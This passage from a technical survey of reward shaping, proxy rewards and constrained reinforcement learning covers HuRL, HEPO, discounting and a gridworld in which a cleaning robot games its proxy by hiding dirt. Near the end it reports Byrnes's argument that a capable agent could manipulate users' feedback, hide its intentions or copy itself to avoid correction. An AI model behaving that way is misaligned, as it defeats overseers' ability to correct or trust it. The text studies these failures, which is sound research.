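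### Letting a quick estimate replace the distant future

TD(Δ) learns its short-horizon estimates from scratch. If the designer already has a rough estimate of long-term value, perhaps from old records, the learner can use it in place of the distant future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call such an estimate a heuristic, written h(s), and their method HuRL. It changes both the reward and the discount:

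r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]

γ̃ = λγ

The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the next state's value that comes from the learner's own estimate at each step. The heuristic supplies the remaining 1 − λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem, while setting λ = 0 removes the need for planning because the learner only compares immediate rewards plus the heuristic.

Suppose γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps. A weight of λ = 0.9 reduces the discount to 0.891 and the horizon to 1/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 9 steps. If the heuristic equals the optimal value V\*, the shorter-horizon problem has the same solution, because (1 − λ)γV\* + λγV\* = γV\*. Potential-based shaping with the same perfect estimate would also reveal the right action through the immediate reward, but it keeps the discount at 0.99, so the learner still estimates returns over a horizon of 100 steps.

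The drawback is bias, because HuRL doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose a faulty heuristic gives states 0, 1 and 2 values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, in the wrong order, and gives the goal 0. With λ = 0.5, a learner that bumps against the wall in state 0 forever earns 0.45/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.82, while walking to the goal earns only 0.77. Raising λ to 0.9 reduces the heuristic's weight enough that the learner walks to the goal, since staying now earns 0.47 and walking earns 0.80.

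This is why HuRL raises λ during training. Early on, the learner has little experience, so even a rough heuristic is better than its own estimate of long-term value. Later its own estimate improves, and the heuristic's errors matter more than the noise it removes. Cheng and colleagues split a policy's total shortfall the same way, into a part from failing to solve the altered problem and a part from having altered it. The second part disappears at λ = 1.

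The bias also depends on the direction of the errors. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, at least one action can deliver what the heuristic promises:

max over a of (r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)]) ≥ h(s)

The faulty heuristic above fails this test in state 0, where it assigns a value of 1 but the best action yields only 0.9. With an improvable heuristic, the bias comes only from underestimating states on the best path. The value function of any real policy is improvable, even if the policy is poor. In a ten-state example, the values of a random policy guided the learner better than those of a short-sighted policy that earned more from the starting state, because the random policy's values rose in the right direction. A cautious heuristic is therefore safer for HuRL than one that is too high in some states.

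Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per method. In one, an arm received a reward of -1 at every step until it reached a target, and the heuristic was based on its distance from the target. HuRL reached the best performance quickly, while soft actor-critic, the standard method, struggled with and without potential-based shaping. In the other four tasks, the heuristic came from the recorded returns of earlier policies. HuRL learned faster overall, but the gain was small for a running robot, and the researchers say it may have settled on a worse policy for a swimming robot. Shortening the horizon without a heuristic didn't help.

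The comparison with potential-based shaping is limited evidence that the short horizon itself helped. The researchers tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic, and they suggest that shaping did badly partly because it changed the scale of the rewards. Müller and Kudenko later showed that the scale and offset of a potential matter a lot, so a better-scaled potential might have done well too. The results for a hopping robot are stronger evidence, because λ worked best at a nearly constant 0.95 and performance dropped when the researchers set it above 0.98.

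### When an approximate value saves exploration

HuRL reduces how far ahead the learner must plan. An approximate value can also reduce how much of the environment it has to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse a learner that has an estimate Ṽ and a factor β such that

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state. The estimate may be far too low, provided that multiplying it by β makes it high enough.

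Their algorithm is based on optimism, which means treating an unfamiliar action as good until experience shows otherwise. An optimistic learner normally has to visit every part of the environment. The new version caps its value estimates at βṼ and makes its exploration bonus proportional to Ṽ, so states that look poor get smaller bonuses. The learner can drop an action once it has enough data to show that

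r(s, a) + β E[Ṽ(s′)] < V\*(s)

It doesn't need to know V\* in advance, because its optimistic estimate for the best action stays at or above V\* with high probability.

Suppose a learner starts in the middle of a maze, where the best route goes right and is worth 8. Moving left earns nothing immediately and leads to a state with Ṽ = 3. If β = 2, the left side can be worth at most 6, so the learner tries the first step left a few times and never explores beyond it. If β = 3, the upper bound rises to 9, which no longer rules out the left side. A modest loss of accuracy in Ṽ can therefore eliminate all the savings in exploration at a particular fork.

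Gupta and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the limit on the learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of states the learner can't rule out this way. Ruling out half the maze therefore lowers the limit's main term by about 30%. This term also shrinks if βṼ is much smaller than the number of steps in an episode, which is the upper limit on value that ordinary optimistic methods use.

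Their simulations matched this account. The estimate helped greatly in a double corridor, where half the states led away from the goal, but much less in a single corridor, where there was only one direction to explore. Learning was about equally fast with β = 1.2 and β = 1.5, but slowed when β was very large. The researchers made each Ṽ by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the experiments show how much a good estimate can help but not how to get one. The theory also assumes a known reward function and few enough states to list.

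HuRL and this method need estimates that err in opposite directions. Low estimates harm HuRL less than high ones, but in this method a cap below the true value can make the learner abandon the best route while exploring. Someone using a podcast forecast in both ways needs a cautious estimate for HuRL and a generous upper limit for this method.

### Mixing horizons

A learner that estimates values under many discounts can also combine them to represent preferences that no single discount can. People often prefer $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, but prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. With one fixed discount, adding a year to both delays can't reverse the choice. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), allows the reversal because the weight falls proportionally faster at first than later.

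Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a group of simple learners, each with its own exponential discount, can together produce hyperbolic discounting. The mathematics is short. Averaging γᵗ evenly over all discounts from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

which is the hyperbolic weight with k = 1. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, use a weighted sum over a limited number of discounts to approximate this. Because each discount has its own ordinary value function, the learner can still use temporal-difference learning.

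Uncertainty about how long an interaction will last can justify combining values learned with different discount factors. Suppose half of a service's subscribers have a 10% chance of leaving each month and the other half have a 1% chance, and the service can't tell them apart. On average, 94.5% stay through the first month. After 50 months, almost everyone still subscribed is from the loyal half, and 98.9% stay through the next month. A single discount factor would be too high at first or too low later.

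Fedus and colleagues tested this in a simple environment where longer paths led to larger rewards but carried an unknown risk of failure at each step. When the assumed distribution of risks was correct, the hyperbolic values had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount they tried, though that discount still picked the right path. When the risks followed a different distribution, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266, so most of the advantage disappeared.

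Their Atari results suggest a different benefit. A learner that used hyperbolic values beat Rainbow, a strong standard method, on 14 of 19 games, but a learner that estimated values over many horizons and acted on only one did about as well. Hyperbolic discounting itself added little, so the gain seems to come from the extra predictions, which may help the network learn useful features of the game. The researchers ran each game only three times, and the extra predictions worked poorly with Rainbow's method for choosing which past steps to replay.

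### Dopamine neurons with different time-scales

Neuroscientists have long used the temporal-difference error to explain the activity of dopamine neurons, which fire more when a reward is better than expected. In the standard model, all these neurons have the same discount factor. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found evidence in mice that individual neurons have different discount factors.

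In a 2023 preprint by Masset and colleagues, mice learned that each of four smells predicted water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. For 50 neurons, the estimated discount averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Exponential discounting fitted single neurons better than hyperbolic discounting, which is consistent with hyperbolic behaviour coming from a mixture of exponential discounts.

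The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The discounts they estimated in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. That suggests the discount is partly a property of the cell, although much of the variation remains unexplained. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* also reports recordings in rats that showed different horizons in different parts of the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals.

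Learning values with several discount factors lets an agent distinguish the size of a reward from its delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in 2 steps and a reward of 1.88 in 8 steps both have a value of 0.81. With γ = 0.5, the first is worth 0.25 and the second only 0.007, so an agent that has both values can tell which reward is coming. Masset and colleagues used this principle to recover the expected delay from the neurons' responses. The recordings support the claim that brains carry information about several horizons, but they don't show that mice need this information to choose well, or that an artificial learner should also use several horizons.

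### Choosing the horizon for each situation

The preprint by Masset and colleagues includes a simulation in which the best horizon changes within a task. The learner moves through a maze with two forks and small random rewards throughout. At the first fork, the large reliable reward is far away, so a short-sighted learner chooses almost at random. At the second, the large reward is close, and a far-sighted learner does worse because it also counts the random rewards beyond it. After limited experience, the learner made the best choices 83% of the time with one discount factor and 94% with two.

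Samiei and colleagues built a learner that adjusts its horizon by state. It keeps separate action values Qᵢ for ten discounts, with horizons from 2 steps to infinity, and combines them as

Q_mix(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a)

A small network sets the weights wᵢ(s), which add up to 1 in every state. It learns them by reducing the mixture's temporal-difference error, computed without discounting, so the undiscounted reward determines how much weight each horizon gets.

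The researchers first measured which single horizons worked best in three grid tasks. Collecting 40 scattered items required a horizon of 16 to 32 steps. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked for reaching a distant goal. In the third task, the learner had to reach a jackpot before it disappeared and then collect smaller rewards, and the best horizon was 128 steps. The researchers then trained the mixture on the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each. Over ten runs, its return stayed between 36 and 40, close to the return of the best single discount for each task. In the last task, it always collected the jackpot, worth 36 of the 40 available points, but collected the small rewards less consistently. In five of the runs, the weights in that task favoured discounts that performed worse when used alone.

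These results are promising for a learner that doesn't have to be tuned to one horizon, but the designers still helped it adapt by resetting its exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed and choosing a different learning rate for each task. A learner in a changing market wouldn't be alerted to each change. The experiments also used small grids with a separate table entry for each state and action, and did not compare the mixture with other methods that adjust the discount.

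### More horizons for the wrong reward

Fedus and colleagues point out that their method models the same rewards over different horizons. TD(Δ) and the mixture by Samiei and colleagues do too. If the reward is wrong, these methods estimate the wrong quantity more accurately. A podcast service that rewards clicks could learn to predict clicks over 10, 100 and 1,000 recommendations, but none of those values would include the listening that follows.

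A longer horizon can even increase the damage. In the corridor with a flat bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right, the learner can walk to the goal, or turn back one step short of it and loop forever:

| Discount | Return for finishing | Return for looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 2.87 |
| 0.99 | 2.47 | 25.4 |

With γ = 0.5, the learner finishes because it gives little weight to later bonuses. As the horizon grows, those bonuses add up, and looping becomes worth far more than reaching the goal. Even if TD(Δ) learned all three sets of values correctly, the learner that used the longest horizon would still never finish.

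## The case for letting the true reward limit the fast signal

More accurate value estimates don't help a learner whose reward is wrong. In the last of the five views, the designer still uses the flawed fast signal but sets a floor, the lowest acceptable level of true reward. The learner collects as much of the fast signal as it can without going below that floor. A podcast service, for example, might want clicks because they bring in advertising money, but not want long-term listening to fall below a set level. Its managers may find it easier to decide how much listening is enough than how many clicks a day of listening is worth.

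### A floor and its price

Researchers model this as a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a second reward function and a limit to an ordinary Markov decision process. If H(π) is the expected return in fast signal under policy π, and J(π) is the expected return in true reward, the learner has to

maximise H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ c

where c is the floor.

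Suppose the podcast service has two kinds of show. For every 100 recommendations, catchy shows get 12 clicks and 30 days of listening, while lasting shows get 6 clicks and 70 days. The policy that gets the most clicks while keeping at least 50 days of listening splits the recommendations evenly between the two kinds, which gives 9 clicks and 50 days.

Many algorithms look for such a policy with the Lagrangian, which turns the floor into a price:

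L(π, α) = H(π) + α(J(π) − c), with α ≥ 0

The multiplier α is the number of clicks that one day of listening is worth. For any fixed α, the learner faces an ordinary problem with the reward h + αr, where h is the fast signal and r is the true reward, so any standard method can train it. The algorithm also adjusts the price:

α ← max(0, α − η(J(π) − c))

The penalty weight rises while the true reward is below the floor and falls while the true reward is above it. If the learner stays above the floor without a penalty, the weight drops to zero.

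In the podcast example, the right weight on listening is 0.15 clicks per day. Catchy shows then score 12 + 0.15 × 30 = 16.5, and lasting shows score 6 + 0.15 × 70 = 16.5. At any lower weight the learner recommends only catchy shows, and at any higher weight only lasting ones. At exactly 0.15 it has no reason to prefer the even split, so a fixed weight can't reliably produce the best policy. An adjustable weight can come close by moving back and forth around 0.15.

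### What happens when the measurement is late

The multiplier update only makes sense if J(π) is evaluated for a policy that has had time to adapt to the current multiplier. Algorithms therefore change the multiplier more slowly than the policy. They can give the multiplier a much smaller learning rate, or hold it fixed until the policy stops improving.

A simulator can measure the true reward almost immediately, but the podcast service has to wait two months. Suppose the service fully retrains its policy every month, then raises the weight on listening by 0.02 if listening was below the floor and lowers it by 0.02 if it was above. If the service could measure listening immediately, the weight would alternate between 0.14 and 0.16, and the service would switch between recommending catchy shows and lasting ones every month.

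When the figures are two months old, the price keeps rising after the service has switched to lasting shows, because the figures still describe the catchy ones. The price climbs to 0.20, and the same delay then lets it fall to 0.10. The service now alternates between five months of catchy shows and five months of lasting ones. Listening still averages 50 days per 100 recommendations, but it stays at 30 for five months at a time.

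Smaller price changes wouldn't reduce these swings, because this learner jumps from one extreme to the other at 0.15. They do help if listening responds gradually. For example, suppose listening changes in proportion to the price, and each update would eventually close a fraction K of the gap between listening and the floor. Without a delay, daily updates settle down as long as K is below 2. With figures that are d days old, K has to be below

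2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

which is about 0.026 for a delay of 60 days. Any update that tries to close more than 2.6% of the gap per day makes the swings grow.

The service could shorten the delay by using a forecast of 60-day listening instead of waiting for the final figure. But the floor would then be only as reliable as the forecast, and a learner trained to maximise clicks could favour shows whose forecasts are too high.

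### Taking the floor from another policy

Choosing the floor on the true reward is also hard. A low floor gives little protection. If no policy can reach the floor, the weight on the true reward keeps rising until the fast signal hardly matters. Two related methods avoid choosing a number by training a second policy and using its true reward as the floor.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) presents the earlier method, EIPO, which is designed for novelty bonuses. These bonuses can distract a learner from rewards it could easily find. EIPO trains a mixed policy on the task reward plus the bonus, and a task-only policy on the task reward alone. It requires the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best possible task-only policy. Since nobody knows that maximum in advance, EIPO compares the mixed policy with the task-only policy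 it has trained so far.

EIPO also works at two speeds. It trains one of its two policies until the objective stops improving before it switches to the other, and it changes the multiplier only when the mixed policy's turn ends. Chen and colleagues found that switching at every iteration hurt performance, and they suspect that neither policy got enough training. Compared with the task reward alone, the novelty bonus greatly improves performance in *Montezuma's Revenge* but makes it much worse in *James Bond*. EIPO matched the better approach in both games, and the researchers report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

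Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, apply the idea to the rewards that people write by hand to guide robots. They call such a reward a heuristic. It is a reward for each step, such as a bonus for moving a hand towards a door handle, whereas HuRL's heuristic is an estimate of long-term value. Their method, HEPO, solves

maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

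where J is the return in task reward, H is the return in heuristic reward, and π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic alone. The floor is therefore whatever the heuristic policy achieves on the real task. The Lagrangian is

J(π) + H(π) + α(J(π) − J(π_H))

so the main policy, which the researchers call the enhanced policy, trains on the reward (1 + α)r + h.

HEPO trains both policies at the same time and needs no more data than ordinary PPO. In each iteration, each policy collects half the attempts, and both then learn from all of them. The enhanced policy is trained on (1 + α)r + h, and the heuristic policy on h. When a policy learns from the other's attempts, it gives more weight to actions that it would be more likely to take than the other policy.

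HEPO then compares the two policies on the task reward. The difference between their returns equals the total discounted advantage of one policy's actions, judged by the other policy's values. If the enhanced policy's actions are usually better than the heuristic policy's average action in the same state, the enhanced policy earns more. HEPO makes this comparison in both directions and averages the results:

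α ← α − (η/2) (E_π[A of π_H] − E_π_H[A of π])

Here A is the advantage in task reward, and each E is an average over attempts by the policy in its subscript. Suppose the enhanced policy succeeds in 60% of its attempts and the heuristic policy in 70%. With η = 1 and accurate estimates, α rises by 0.1, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and the weight on the task reward rises from 1.5 to 1.6.

The two methods can give different results for the cup-shelving robot with its bonus of 0.5 for each lift. The rough policy shelves only half the cups but earns 1.0 per cup because it lifts them all, while the gentle policy shelves 60% and earns 0.9. A robot trained on lifting alone learns the rough policy, so HEPO's floor is 0.5. The rough policy meets this floor and earns more than the gentle one, so HEPO chooses it.

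If EIPO's task-only policy learns the gentle approach, the floor is 0.6. The rough policy then falls short, and α rises. Once α reaches 1.5, the gentle policy earns 2.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 and the rough one only 2.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. But if the task-only policy never shelves a cup, EIPO's floor is zero and it allows the rough policy too. Each method protects the true reward only as well as its second policy performs, so HEPO's floor is lowest when its heuristic is worst.

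### How HEPO performed

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. Nine tasks came from IsaacGym, a robotics simulator, and 20 from a benchmark for two-handed manipulation. The task reward measured progress, such as distance travelled, or gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each task came with a heuristic that its designers had tuned carefully.

Averaged over the tasks, HEPO had a 62% probability of beating a policy trained only on the heuristic, and the confidence interval stayed above 50%. This advantage is modest, but no other method in the comparison improved on the heuristic alone. Adding the task reward and the heuristic with a fixed weight did slightly worse, though EIPO and HuRL did better than training on the task reward alone.

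In a smaller test on three kinds of robot task, the researchers used a task-only policy as HEPO's floor, as EIPO does. Performance fell noticeably and was sometimes worse than with the heuristic alone. A task-only policy learns without a heuristic and often achieves little on hard robot tasks, so it sets a low floor.

The researchers also asked twelve graduate students with varying experience in machine learning and robotics to write a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students had a short time to write the reward, watch videos of the resulting policy and revise it. One group worked with HEPO and the other with PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained policies with each method on all twelve rewards. In the table, a score of 1 matches a policy trained on the original expert reward, and each score averages the middle half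 of the runs.

| Method | Score | Probability of beating the heuristic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic alone (PPO) | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO scored significantly higher than PPO on nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the students' rewards had badly scaled terms. One gave the penalty for large actions a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. Two others had the wrong sign and rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet.

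This is good evidence that HEPO can work with a poor heuristic, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence that the floor was responsible, because HEPO also trained on the task reward, while PPO trained only on the heuristic. The 29-task comparison better separates the effect of the floor from the effect of training on the task reward, because it includes a fixed mixture of both rewards.

### Invariance or improvement

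Lee and colleagues use these results to argue against the main principle behind potential-based shaping, that an added reward should leave the best policy unchanged. In their view, designers add a heuristic to get a better policy than they would without it. Policy invariance only preserves the best possible policy, which a learner with limited training may never get near. They argue that a method should instead aim to beat the policy that the heuristic produces by itself.

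Their evidence is that potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone on the 29 tasks and scored zero when it used the students' rewards. They also count HuRL among the methods that rely on invariance, although HuRL restores the original problem only when its mixing weight reaches 1.

Defenders of potential-based shaping can fairly reply that the experiment used a poor potential. Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, so the learner received γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ at each step. A potential works best when it estimates a state's long-term value, which can be very different from a one-step reward. Suppose the heuristic reward equals a robot's running speed, and the robot runs steadily at 2 metres per second. The original heuristic gives it 2 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, so the robot gets almost nothing for running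 well. The HuRL comparison has the same weakness, because it also uses a one-step reward where the method needs a long-term value.

Scale could also matter, as it did in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, and their learned potentials beat the true reward alone on every robot-arm task. A well-chosen potential might therefore still work, and Lee and colleagues' results show only that designers can't simply turn an ordinary heuristic reward into one.

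HEPO already estimates the heuristic policy's task values when it updates α. Using those values as the potential, with a suitable scale, would make the comparison much fairer, even if, as HEPO's supporters can point out, people usually have a rough reward rather than a good estimate of long-term value. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, even with unlimited training. For now, HEPO has better results on these tasks but a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping.

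### Penalising known forms of gaming

HEPO and EIPO require the true reward during training. When it is unavailable, the designer can instead limit particular kinds of behaviour. Osei (2026) tested this with a simulated cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*.

The robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry one unit of dirt to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can raise the proxy by hiding dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. During training, its reward was the change in the proxy plus a potential-based shaping reward for moving closer to dirt or the bin. After 500 episodes, the robot covered two units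 of dirt and delivered none. Its final proxy reward was 23 out of a possible 24, and its true reward was 0.

Osei then added a cost of 1 for each act of covering, and another 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end. The new reward was

change in proxy + shaping − 2 × cost

After 800 episodes, the robot no longer covered any dirt. It delivered two units out of four, and its final proxy reward was again 23. The multiplier stayed at 2 throughout training, so it was a fixed penalty rather than one that adjusts to enforce a floor.

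The cost measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly in this grid. Covering a unit of dirt adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. Delivering it adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward, and picking it up without delivering it adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. Over an episode, therefore,

total proxy gain = true reward + total cost

If the program stopped every episode before the cost could exceed a limit K, the true reward would always be at least the total proxy gain minus K. Osei proves this but didn't train a robot with such a limit. The equation also depends on each unit of dirt having exactly one outcome, which would rarely be true outside such a simple environment.

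Osei describes the final policy as free of both kinds of gaming, but the reported totals don't support this. The proxy gain was 3, the true reward 2 and the cost 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying a unit of dirt. Discounting may have contributed, because with γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after the robot picks up dirt is worth only about 0.98 at pickup. Ignoring shaping, the robot then does slightly better by picking up dirt for an immediate gain of 1 and never delivering it than by leaving it on the floor.

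The penalty may also explain only part of the improvement. Half of each training batch for the second robot came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which Osei describes only as part of the fix. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the original robot. Both robots also trained on just one layout.

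### Letting the slow reward set the weights

A floor only matters when the true reward is at risk of falling below it. Two-level optimisation, also known as bi-level optimisation, instead uses the slow reward to decide how much each fast signal should count. The lower level trains a policy on a weighted sum of n fast signals:

π(w) = the policy that maximises w₁H₁(π) + … + wₙHₙ(π)

The upper level looks for the weights w that maximise J(π(w)), the true reward earned by the resulting policy. The lower level can learn every day from plentiful data, while the upper level needs only an occasional measurement of the true reward.

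In the corridor where every step to the right earned a bonus of 0.5, the learner looped forever and never reached the goal. An upper level could fix this by lowering the bonus below about 0.27. Walking to the goal then becomes the best policy, and the true return rises from 0 to 0.81. But the true return stays at 0 for every bonus between 0.27 and 0.5, so small adjustments would not reveal that a lower bonus is better. The upper level therefore has the same problem with rare rewards that the fast signal was meant to solve for the lower level.

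Tuning the weights can also be slow, because each test requires training a new policy and waiting for the outcome. A podcast service could test several sets of weights at once on different groups of listeners, but if each round depended on the results of the last, it could still complete only about six rounds a year.

### Users as the upper level

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a two-level scheme for general-purpose AI agents. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook that advises designers to reward only the outcome they want. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from "grounded" signals, which measure the effects of an agent's actions on the world, such as exam results, heart rate, profit and energy use.

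A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit each user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for someone who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use those reports to adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals as the lower level, so a little human feedback could direct a great deal of independent learning.

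They think this could make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. For example, an agent told to make paperclips would receive signs of human concern, and its reward would change before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone games the system. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

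The proposal is only a sketch. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay from August 2026, points out that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should change what the agent has already learned.

Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent would find harmful ways to raise any of these signals, such as attaching a step counter to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, and he calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The top-level feedback isn't safe either,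 because the agent could pressure or manipulate people into making it positive.

Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. If a system does something unwanted, its developers switch it off, change the reward and train it again. But an agent good enough at planning would treat such a correction as an obstacle to its goal, and might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere to avoid it. The upper level therefore can't rely on being able to change that agent's reward.

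A commenter on the post suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might concede that the sketch isn't a full solution, but argue that alignment is a normal engineering problem and that developers will have time to improve their methods before any AI can do catastrophic damage. Byrnes answered that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a practical solution. In a podcast quoted in the post, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

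Another commenter doubts that an agent would learn to force people to approve of it, since early in training it would be too weak to try this without getting negative feedback. Byrnes replies that a capable learner can move beyond its early lessons, just as a chess program that learns to protect its queen can still discover when to sacrifice it. He accepts that slow feedback could work until the agent became capable enough to take control of the reward. Until then, people could give a reward only after checking that a project had succeeded, and an agent able to learn from such rare rewards could do a lot of profitable work.

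Sutton's wider views suggest that he is less worried about AI systems having goals of their own. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that at a conference in May 2025 he favoured "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. That doesn't answer the objection that an agent might gain more by manipulating its users than by cooperating with them.

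No experiment has tested the full proposal, and the disagreement is largely about whether corrections would arrive in time. Silver and Sutton suggest that waiting for real-world results, such as those from drug trials, may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. But slow results also delay the user feedback that is supposed to correct a bad reward. A user may notice within a day that a fitness plan is exhausting but take years to find out that it has damaged their joints.

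## How much harm comes from rewarding steps towards a goal

Many fast signals mark real progress. A robot has to lift a cup before it can shelve it, and a learner may have to pick up a key before it can open a door. Potential-based shaping rewards such steps but deducts the reward if the learner undoes them. Leaving out the deduction would be simpler, but it can do significant harm even when the reward is small.

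Marklund and colleagues argue against a hopeful version of this view. In that version, a learner that earns reward in states people consider valuable should learn to pass through those states, and so do the task roughly as a person would.

Some early results fit this view. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained learners that never saw the true reward. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a neural network learned a reward that explained their choices, and the learner trained on that reward. In the racing game *Enduro*, a learner that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained on their choices beat A3C, a standard method trained on the game's score. But this was a single run, and DQN, another method trained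 on the game's score, did about as well.

### Confusing value with reward

A state can have a high value without giving any reward, because it leads to reward later. Marklund and colleagues use the term "conflation" for a proxy reward that mixes the two. If r is the true reward, V\* the value under the best policy and r̂ the proxy, then r̂ conflates reward and value when

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV\*

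for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants c (which must be positive) and k allow for a change of scale or a fixed shift, neither of which affects the ranking of policies here. Marklund and colleagues rank policies by their average reward per step, so V\* counts future reward above or below the best policy's average.

The example has three states. The learner spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it has probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state. The learner can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state.

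Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/30. A learner that always tries to move spends an average of 30 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each round takes 32 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 19/32 per step.

Now suppose the designer notices that the intermediate state is only one step from the goal, and changes its proxy reward from −1 to 1. A round then earns a proxy reward of 21, or 21/32 per step. But a learner that stays in the intermediate state earns a proxy reward of 1 at every step. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average in this environment.

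| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | True reward plus change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/32 ≈ 0.59 | 21/32 ≈ 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the intermediate state gives a reward of x, going round averages (x + 20)/32 per step and staying averages x. Staying is therefore better when x is above 20/31, or about 0.65. At that threshold, the goal's reward is still 31 times as large as the intermediate state's, but the learner can reach the goal only once every 32 steps.

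The last column shows what happens if the designer keeps the true reward and gives the intermediate state a potential of 2. Entering that state adds 2 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 2, and staying in it changes nothing. These changes cancel over each round, so every policy keeps its true average reward.

In this example, the value of the intermediate state is 17.8 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the goal is 19.4 higher. A reward of 1 in the intermediate state is therefore equivalent to a β of about 0.11, and the best policy changes at about 0.09. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their three states. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because mixing in a share β of the value adds roughly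 βM to the intermediate state's reward, while going round gives only about εM per step. The proof's bounds are conservative. For β = 0.1, they require an M above 900, although an M of 20 is already enough when ε = 1/30.

Looking further ahead can make the trap worse, as it did with the flat bonus in the corridor. With the payment of 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, leaving the intermediate state is worth about 51 and staying is worth 50, so the learner still leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving is worth about 84 and staying is worth 100, so the learner stays.

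### Tasks where a small payment is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The environment must have high-reward states that the learner can't visit often, and high-value states that the learner can visit often but whose true reward is well below average.

Suppose the first property in the example changed, so that the learner always left the common state after one step. A round would take three steps, and staying in the intermediate state would be the better choice only if its reward were more than 10. An intermediate reward of half the goal reward would therefore be safe. Because safety depends on this property too, a designer can't judge whether a reward is safe from its size alone.

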